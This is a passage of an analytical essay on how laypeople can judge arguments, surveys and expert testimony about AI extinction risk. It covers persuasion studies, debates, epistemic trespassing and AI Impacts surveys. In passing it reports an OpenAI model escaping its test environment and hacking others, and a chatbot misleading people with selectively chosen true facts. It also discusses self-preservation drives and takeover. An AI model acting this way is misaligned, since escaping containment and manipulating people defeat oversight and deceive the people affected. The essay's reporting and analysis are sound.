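That is close to Alexander's premise, but the participants were judging claims about which far more is known than about future AI. Very large changes of mind were somewhat more informative. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Because nearly all the theories were false, a shift that large has a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.3 in favour of the side that produced it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and a reader who gave a claim a 1% probability would still raise it only to 2.3%.

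Checking an advocate's individual facts gives limited protection. In the first experiment, the chatbot arguing for the conspiracy raised belief by 10.7 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, presumably because it selected true but misleading facts. A non-expert who looks up every claim they can check in a book about AI, and finds them all correct, may be in the same position. A direct reply helped much more. After a second conversation, in which participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and heard its false claims rebutted, their belief dropped by 19 points and ended lower than it had begun.

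In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to change strangers' opinions on British policy questions in text chats, and set AI models the same task. The people included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give money to charity. The AI models were probably effective because of how much they said.

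The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

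These are associations between averages for 13 groups, so they do not prove that making more claims changes people's minds, though the experiment with the slowed AI suggests that it does. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test arguments about AI risk, and their policy questions had no correct answers, so they could not measure whether listeners judged correctly. The results still give non-experts a reason to distrust the impression that a speaker must be right because he has so much to say. Goldman's suggestion that a listener can notice which expert always has a rebuttal also looks weaker if a fluent persuader can produce rebuttals of any quality and the listener cannot tell good ones from bad.

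### Two audiences

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of how arguments about AI risk affect a live audience. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares summarised his and Yudkowsky's book in a talk of about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed.

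Respondents chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, but this overstates the typical change, since the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. Newcomers' answers changed the most.

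| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | Respondents | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

(One more respondent had heard nothing about the topic before. Rounding accounts for the row that adds up to 101%.)

The 20% in the last row is two people out of ten, too few to treat as the verdict of better-informed people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also simply have known the arguments already. Someone who knows an argument, good or bad, has already adjusted their view to it and has no reason to adjust again. Newcomers would change their views more than experts under either explanation, so the pattern does not help to decide between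 them.

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. This ratio compares two hypotheses about the audience, so it isn't evidence about AI. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. That split is about 3,734 times as probable if each person had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, the proportion observed that night, as it is if both directions were equally likely. A talk about Velikovsky that moved the same numbers of people up and down would give the same ratio.

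Even the shift is hard to interpret, for several reasons. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of the respondents already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction with a speaker who expects it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher figure. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper. They interpret the accompanying rise in confidence, which was largest among those who had known little, as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. The rise might equally worry a reader of Alexander's essay, since Alexander also felt sure after each book. The second survey came straight after the event,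 so it could not show whether the shift lasted. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI were 12.9 points closer to its position right after the conversation but only 1.9 points closer five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders had faded to almost nothing.

A debate in June 2023 had moved an audience slightly in the opposite direction. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience were in favour and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% were in favour and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's page of results, lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners by a swing of three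 points, although most of the audience still voted for the motion.

Even that small swing is doubtful. Von Wendt (2023) says in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently failed at the end and the organisers had to ask people for their second vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many replied. The organisers first showed a result of 61% to 39%, which they later corrected. Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) posted a notice saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The totals cannot show how many people changed their minds, because the swing would also have been three points if 20% of the audience had switched to LeCun's side and 17% to Bengio's.

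People who watched the same debate disagreed about who had argued well. Von Wendt, who was already worried about AI, thought LeCun and Mitchell had a much weaker case but came across as convincing. A sceptical commenter replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but said he had still moved a little towards Bengio's side because they had told him only things he already believed. His reasoning is sound, and it shows that a listener can be right to move towards the side he thinks lost.

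### What message tests measure

The arguments do less well in surveys with larger and less committed samples. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how AI Impacts, a research group, asked about 570 Americans for their probability of an AI catastrophe, showed each person one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. People rated every argument, including one that served as a control, between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was. In the first survey, many more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The group attributed this at least partly to having printed counterarguments alongside the arguments, and one of the organisers called it embarrassing that adding counterarguments could so dramatically reverse the direction of the effect. The organisers called the survey casual, but if counterarguments matter this much, whether people raise or lower their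 estimates may depend more on what else they are shown than on the strength of the case.

Campaigners have instead mostly tested whether a message makes people want to act. In a test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and that jobs and children were the most promising. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that registered their reactions to messages about AI as they listened. It recommends beginning with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and leaving future catastrophe until last. Focus groups are not a controlled experiment, but the advice agrees with the survey. Neither result shows that the risk is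 small, because a warning can be true even if it doesn't make people want to act.

People who call a risk likely in a survey also haven't necessarily absorbed the argument for it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said human extinction from AI was likely, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of those who called extinction likely may believe in the danger but think nothing can be done. Others may agree politely and carry on as before, as Alexander does with theories of the Bronze Age.

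A shift like the one at Harvard can show that many listeners had not met the arguments before, or did not hold their earlier views firmly. It would be evidence about AI only if the same listeners would have been less likely to shift after an equally skilful case for a false conclusion. Nobody tested that at Harvard, and the conspiracy experiments give little reason to assume it. An organiser could learn more by randomly assigning half the audience to hear LeCun instead of Soares for the same hour. If newcomers who heard LeCun lowered their estimates of the risk as much as those who heard Soares raised theirs, the new estimates would mainly reflect which speaker they had heard. If Soares changed his listeners' estimates much more, LeCun might have the weaker case, or he might just be the worse speaker.

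## Who counts as an expert, and what may bias them

Listeners who can't check the arguments or rely on their own sense of being convinced may try to find out who is qualified to speak. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are plainly experts on neural networks. They are less clearly experts on human extinction, because judging that risk takes more than knowing how to build AI systems.

### Which expertise the question needs

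The question breaks up into smaller ones, which different people study.

| Question | Expertise that bears on it |
|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become, and how soon? | Machine learning, economics, forecasting |
| Will training produce systems that seek power against their makers' wishes? | Machine learning, AI safety research |
| Will companies and governments notice the danger and stop? | The study of firms, regulation and international politics |
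| Could such a system defeat humanity's attempts to regain control? | Computer security, biosecurity, the study of war |

LeCun's claim that language models won't reach human-like intelligence falls in the first row, where his career is directly relevant. His claim that proper standards would make AI development safer than building jet aircraft is also about companies and regulators, where his career gives him less of an advantage. Hinton's career likewise gives him less of an advantage when he talks about engineered viruses. Forecasting is a separate skill, since someone can understand a subject well and still be bad at estimating how likely future events are.

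In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky claimed that no field of experts was devoted to the arrival of "transformative AI" (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) or to the idea that this might be the most important century in history. He was not writing about extinction specifically. Estimating the date alone, he wrote, drew on machine learning, neuroscience, animal behaviour, growth economics, philosophy and history, and no job or credential made anyone an expert on the whole question. He wasn't sure that an academic discipline would suit such work, which he thought was closer to predicting an election than to political science.

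Karnofsky also objected to leaving the forecasts to AI researchers. He saw signs that they weren't thinking very hard about the matter, and he compared relying on them to asking solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change. Such companies have some relevant knowledge, but they specialise in something else.

His claim is less true in 2026 than it was in 2021. People now work full time on the first two rows of the table. METR measures what AI systems can do, the AI Futures Project makes detailed forecasts, and Bengio chairs an international report on AI safety. But an outsider, titotal, exposed many of the errors in the *AI 2027* forecast, and a mature field would probably have caught them sooner. There is still no recognised training that covers all four rows, and no agreed way to tell who is good at combining them.

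Some worried researchers nevertheless speak of a scientific consensus. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts such a consensus, and finds the consensus in the AI safety community "and beyond it", citing open letters with thousands of signatures. He calls AI researchers who doubt the risk the "wrong experts", since someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. The comparison is fair for the lower rows of the table, but weaker when a sceptic disputes what neural networks can learn, because AI researchers have expertise in that. And if only safety researchers count as experts, their agreement is to be expected, because people who doubt the risk seldom choose a career in preventing it.

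### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. For example, Linus Pauling won a Nobel prize for chemistry and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found that the doses did not have the effects he claimed. For Ballantyne, experts need enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and trespassers lack one or both.

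Trespassing is hardest to notice with what he calls hybridized questions, which people answer by combining evidence or techniques from several fields. His example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The question of AI risk fits this description, so almost anyone who gives an overall probability of catastrophe is trespassing in some field, including a political scientist who knows how governments handle dangerous technology but not how engineers train a neural network.

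Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. He considers three defences. The experts might have reason to think that the other field contains nothing relevant, as he thinks is true of astrology. Their own field's evidence might settle the matter conclusively, or their skills might transfer to the other field. He thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of these. Knowing that another field is worthless is much harder than calling it worthless, and it would be odd for informed people to keep arguing if someone's evidence were conclusive.

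The third defence, that expertise in one field transfers to another, is the natural one for a computer scientist. Ballantyne illustrates transfer with a 1941 experiment in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Experimenters had explained to some of them how water bends light. When the target moved to a new depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Their knowledge transferred because light bends in the same way at any depth. Worried and sceptical researchers disagree about whether a superhuman system would resemble present ones closely enough for knowledge of them to transfer, so neither side can take the defence for granted.

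Experts can also avoid trespassing by answering a narrower question, as LeCun does when he confines himself to language models. Ballantyne also counts a claim as narrower when an expert says only what would follow if another field established something. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional in this way, but "everyone dies" still depends on how governments and armies would respond, so the condition only partly avoids trespassing.

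In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient about the skills and evidence that outsiders bring. But they think outsiders nearly always lack the know-how that comes with long experience in a field, which is needed to judge whom to take seriously and when to be careful about dissenting.

Ballantyne's idea mainly helps a listener discount confidence. It weakens "zero concerns" and "everyone dies" more than Hinton's answer, since he admits that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. It does not tell the listener what to believe instead, because someone who moves away from 0% and from near-certainty could still settle on almost any probability.

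### Is AI risk a cognitive island?

People can usually recognise expertise they don't share. Passengers who know nothing about aircraft design have reason to trust aeronautical engineers, and the profession that licenses them, because planes rarely crash. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls such a domain "obvious" because outsiders can tell from its results whether its experts succeed. In a "subtle" domain they can't, though they may have an indirect test. For example, outsiders can't judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors run.

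A cognitive island is a domain that is both subtle and isolated, meaning it has no link of this kind to a domain with a public test. Only people who already have the expertise can recognise it in others. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. He also describes cognitive swamps, which are near-islands where tests exist but are obscure or slow to arrive. High finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

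Non-experts can tell who is good at building AI, because anyone can see whether a chatbot works. They have no similar way to tell who is right about whether a future system would take control. That claim can't be tested directly until such a system exists, and by then it might be too late. A decade without a takeover would not settle the matter either, since even if the risk over that decade were 10%, there would be a 90% chance that no takeover happened.

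Machine learning might give outsiders an indirect way to check claims about AI risk, as nuclear engineering does for particle physics. But outsiders trust the physics because engineers need it to build reactors. If AI engineers can build chatbots without using the theory of how advanced systems would seek power, a working chatbot is no evidence for or against the theory. Safety researchers also make claims about how present systems behave when they have a chance to break rules, and outsiders could learn something from the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Outsiders can therefore check part of the case for AI risk, and they can judge a claim better when it concerns systems that already exist.

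On what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, people have to use their own views of a subject to choose experts, who then confirm those views. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber and stresses that people can end up in one without being lazy or acting in bad faith. A reader inclined to worry about AI may accept Yampolskiy's standard and listen to safety researchers, while a reader inclined to doubt the risk may think that only people who build the systems understand them. Each will find highly qualified people who agree with them. Nguyen adds that two such readers could not settle their dispute by appealing to experts, because they would first have to agree on who the experts are.

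### Does it take an expert to choose one?

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, extends the worry to every field with a persistent dispute. He argues that novices would need real expertise to use Goldman's five sources of evidence as Goldman intended. Novices who tried would be trespassing themselves, and would judge less reliably than an expert from another field.

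Levy finds problems with each criterion on the list. A skilled debater can outshine a better scientist. Agreement among experts counts for less if they have merely followed one another, but all scientists depend on their colleagues, and only an insider can tell how much dependence is healthy in a given field. A novice who relies on appraisals by other experts must still decide which appraisers to trust. Lasting disputes have people with strong credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to the campaign against climate science. Track records are often disputed too, and economists and epidemiologists still argue about whether Covid-19 lockdowns did more good than harm. Climate scientists also have interests that could bias them, because they depend on grants and prestige. Levy doubts that a novice who seriously wonders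 whom to trust could tell whether these pressures distort their judgement less than oil money distorts their opponents'.

Levy says that people use these cues to extend trust they already have, and he does not conclude that the cues are useless. Someone who trusts a university will trust the professors it appoints. Someone who starts by trusting unreliable institutions will end up trusting unreliable experts, however carefully they check credentials. In the dispute over AI, trusting universities and scientific prizes is a reasonable place to start, but it leads to trusting both Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the risk.

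Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* offers a partial reply. He too thinks little of debating skill and reputation as cues, but he argues that laypeople can know how scientists are selected. Scientists need training or talent, are rewarded for rigour and have to compete with rivals. Laypeople may therefore treat them as experts in a minimal sense, until they learn that something has gone wrong, and then look for broad agreement among them. This works for climate change but can't settle a dispute in which the scientists are divided. Laypeople can still use Grundmann's negative signs in such a dispute. He thinks they should not follow the lead of a scientist who has misrepresented opponents or has a stake in the conclusion, even if that scientist is a real expert. Honesty and impartiality don't show that anyone is right, since people who know nothing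 can have both.

The best answer to Levy is probably more modest than Grundmann's. In a footnote, Levy grants that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the judge can start from what the rivals agree on. Ballantyne, also in a footnote, points out that Socrates could catch people contradicting themselves without being an expert in their subjects. Readers of the *AI 2027* dispute were in a similar position, since they didn't need an opinion about the code once the forecasters had admitted some of the errors. Goldman asked only for grounds to give one view somewhat more credence than its rival, and agreed facts and contradictions can supply those grounds on particular points. They don't produce a general ranking of worried and sceptical researchers, and Levy seems to be right about that.

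### What AI researchers know of the safety literature

Yampolskiy complains that many sceptics have never read the work they reject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a similar claim. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Of those who stated their occupation, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

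Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For seven of the statements, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
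|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
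| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differ about self-preservation, but they differ much more about whether existing methods can produce AGI and whether people could switch off a dangerous system. The averages for safety researchers warrant caution because each is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people.

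Field found two patterns in the answers. In the first, which Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" view, people who expected AI systems to be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always turn the systems off, and they were more likely to want AGI soon. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought that researchers should be concerned. These are correlations, and they don't divide the respondents into two separate camps. If 77% think that researchers should be concerned and 43% think that the risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both, assuming that the same people answered both questions.

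Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals are. For example, a system told to cure a disease and a system told to make money would both do worse if someone switched them off. This idea is central to the case for worrying about AI, but 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term.

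Not knowing a term is weak evidence that someone doesn't know the idea behind it. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them were unfamiliar with the technical term for why this would happen. Respondents were also often unfamiliar with terms from their own subject. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

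People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The contrast was clearer for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

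Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. On that reading, people who study the arguments become worried because the arguments are good. But people who are already worried have more reason to study the arguments, which would produce the same correlation even if the arguments were bad. For example, people who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely than others to believe in it. The correlation is also small, and the few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of it, since they knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else. A sceptic could even argue that some of the worry comes from unfamiliarity with ordinary machine learning, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about it.

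The survey included a small experiment that could help separate these readings. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: an account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a general warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough for him to conclude that the texts had any effect. This is slight evidence against the idea that knowledge produces worry, but only 87 people got past this stage, so about 22 would have read each text, and they spent less than five minutes on it. Randomly assigning people to a term's course on AI safety would be a much better test.

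Field lists the small sample and low response rate among the study's limitations, and notes that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. He adapted his categories of objections from Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Yampolskiy works at the University of Louisville, and Field has an email address there. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to read the tables as well as the conclusions, as the 63% and 21% figures show.

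### Interests on both sides

Yampolskiy argues that researchers and executives whose salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be dangerous, just as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. But according to the distraction argument, warnings may also benefit AI companies by attracting investment, so a listener has to know more about a particular speaker's situation to judge which way that speaker may be biased.

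Self-selection also affects both groups. People who fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to apply for jobs in safety research, and people who find that fear absurd are more likely to be comfortable building AI. Each group's opinion therefore partly reflects who joined it, and the two groups would disagree even if neither had learned anything at work.

Funding can preserve disagreement about the risk. A safety organisation that decided the danger was negligible would lose its reason to exist, and an AI company that decided the danger was grave would find it harder to justify its product. Karnofsky discloses that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he relied on its technical reports. He also agrees with critics that the discussion of these topics was small, homogeneous and insular. Open Philanthropy asked outside economists, neuroscientists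 and machine-learning researchers to review several of the reports, and he acknowledges that some reviewers disagreed on significant points. Outside review is a real check, but it doesn't remove the financial incentives.

Dissenters on either side may be at a disadvantage. Levy argues that gathering the evidence to overturn a scientific consensus might take years of money and cooperation from colleagues who think the project mistaken, even if success would bring great rewards, as is often said. A sceptic inside a safety organisation could face this difficulty, and so could a worried engineer whose employer wants the next model finished. Publicity, by contrast, rewards people who hold strong views. "Zero concerns" and a 10% chance that everyone dies both make headlines, but a researcher who thinks the evidence unclear is less likely to get a call from a journalist.

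### A resignation and a letter

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 and his warning about extinction seem free of commercial interest. People who give up a job over a danger probably believe in it. Their sincerity rules out the explanation that they gave the warning to help their employer, but they can still be mistaken. People who choose to work on AI safety may also have been worried before they saw anything inside the company.

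The likelihood ratio depends on how many such resignations we should expect if the risk is not real. Suppose that AI companies employ 1,000 researchers in a position to raise the alarm. If the danger is real, each has a 0.4% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year, and if it isn't, a 0.2% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is then

real: 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%
not real: 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

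The ratio is only about 1.1, even though the danger doubles each person's chance of resigning, because in a large workforce somebody will probably resign in alarm either way. Newspapers then report the person who leaves and not the 999 who stay. With the same invented rates, six resignations in a year would be almost nine times as probable if the danger were real, provided that the six people decided independently. Exactly one resignation would be evidence against the danger, because about four would be expected if it were real. That outcome is nearly four times as probable if the danger isn't real (about 27%) as if it is (about 7%).

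An employee can also report something outsiders could not otherwise know, such as a test result or a safety rule that the company ignored. A specific allegation of this kind is much more useful than a probability such as Coxon's figure of more than 10%, because others can investigate the allegation and the company can answer it.

We should assess the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, also from 2026, in the same way. A letter shows that more than one person is concerned, and its signatories know the systems better than most people do. But signing is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and smaller still if many colleagues sign or the employer already sympathises. We should expect some employees to sign such a letter whether or not the risk is real, since some joined the industry because they were worried about it. The number of signatures therefore means little unless we also know how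 many people had the chance to sign and didn't. Signatures from people who used to dismiss the danger, or whose own projects would suffer from a slower pace, would be harder to explain if the risk were not real.

### When bias is evidence

A speaker's interests matter to the extent that the listener is relying on the speaker's word. If Huang would put the risk at 0% whatever the truth was, a listener should ignore his figure, but should not raise their estimate of the danger because he denied it. If a safety organisation would warn of catastrophe under any circumstances, its warnings carry no information, but they aren't evidence that AI is safe either. Most speakers' interests make them more likely to say something, but not certain to say it whatever the truth is, so their word is still evidence, though weaker.

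This also suggests a way round part of Levy's objection. He is right that a novice can't easily measure whether grants distort judgement more than share prices do, but the novice can ask of each speaker whether they would have said the same thing if it were false. The answer will be rough. It is clearest when people speak against their interests, as when a company publishes a damaging test result or a researcher worried about AI risk reports an error in a favourite argument.

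A speaker's motives matter much less when others can check the reasons given. The doubling times in *AI 2027* add up to 45 months whether or not titotal disliked the forecasters, and asking who paid for the calculation would not answer it. An interest can still affect what a speaker leaves out, and a selection of true facts can mislead, as it did with the conspiracy chatbots. A speaker's interest is therefore a good reason to read the other side too.

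Most of the accusations of bias in the AI dispute concern people who offer both testimony and arguments. LeCun's company would benefit if language models turned out to be a dead end. A listener can reasonably give less weight to his confidence that they are, but researchers with no stake in his company can still judge his reasons on their merits. Hinton's remark that Huang wants to sell chips likewise gives a listener reason to ignore Huang's estimate of 0%, but it doesn't support Hinton's own estimate of 10%.

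## How much expert numbers and changes of mind should count

Surveys include researchers whom journalists seldom interview. AI Impacts, the group that tested short arguments on about 570 Americans, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. These surveys give a non-expert a rough idea of how many specialists are worried, but the count is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the respondents reached their answers and how much they relied on each other.

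### Two surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts received survey responses from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it had contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes three versions of a question about extinction, which were assigned at random. The most widely used version asked how likely it was that AI progress would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment and the much higher mean.

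AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
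| Mean on the same question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Respondents who gave at least 10%, all three versions combined | about 47% | 51% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled in fourteen months, but the third row shows that researchers' views changed much less than that. Many people evidently answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of all respondents choose 10% or more. The mean rose by about two points. The replies date from 2024, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026, such as the escape of OpenAI's model from its test environment.

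With so few replies, the respondents may differ from the field as a whole. In 2023 Grace and colleagues paid people to take part, gave few hints about the subject beforehand, and found no sign of a large bias. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, which counts against the suspicion that campaigners filled in the forms. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the method because of misunderstandings. Still, nobody knows what the 85% who didn't reply think. On the extreme assumption that they all put the risk near zero, only about 7% of the people contacted would give it 10% or more (0.15 × 0.47). The 2024 sample probably also underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts drew on.

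### What rewording does to the answers

Everyone in the 2023 survey was also asked to suppose that machines could do every task better than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the direct question about catastrophe. If anything, it should have been higher, because the question assumed advanced AI had arrived and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Having to split 100% among five options probably lowered it.

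One of the three extinction questions was specifically about people's inability to control AI systems. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by AI in general. But 51% of the people who got this version gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the general version. A gap that small could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if naming a specific cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

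Rewording affects dates even more. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation better, or nearly so. Yet respondents put the two 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of doing every task better than people, respondents typically said 17. When the question instead named future years and asked for the probability by each, the answers implied 34. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be less susceptible to such effects.

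Survey results also depend on whether researchers are asked about worries or probabilities. In the 2024 survey, more than 40% of researchers thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, but 83% thought the same of false information such as deepfakes. Portfolio contrasts this with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when asked to answer in their own words. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI might pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 64% called it very or somewhat plausible. These results are compatible, since someone can find a catastrophe plausible, give it a 5% chance and worry more about deepfakes. But people arguing for or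 against the risk can still pick a survey that suits them.

The rough results are the most reliable. On each of the four 2023 questions about catastrophe, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Most respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

### What a typical answer is worth

To see how a mean can be three times a median, suppose ten researchers give these percentages:

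0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The last two people account for almost three quarters of the mean, but the median would be the same even if the last one had said 100%, because it doesn't depend on how high the highest estimates are. If a reader thought that one of the ten had the right figure but had no idea which, the mean would be the sensible probability to adopt. But the mean is easy to distort. If one respondent in twenty misread the question and wrote 100%, the mean would rise by about five percentage points.

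A large gap between the two figures is a sign that researchers disagree, and reporting only one figure hides this. Answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, so "Researchers think the chance is 5%" misleadingly suggests a field that has looked into the matter and settled on a low number.

Many of the individual answers are probably weak evidence of the risk. A researcher who has never worked through the question may say 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and there is some reason to doubt that this person would have answered differently if the danger had been much greater. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though between the last two, researchers moved their forecast of when machines will be able to do every task 13 years earlier. If catastrophe depends on such machines, we might expect a change that large to have moved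 the median at least a little. The 5% looks more like a customary figure for an unlikely event than an estimate of the risk.

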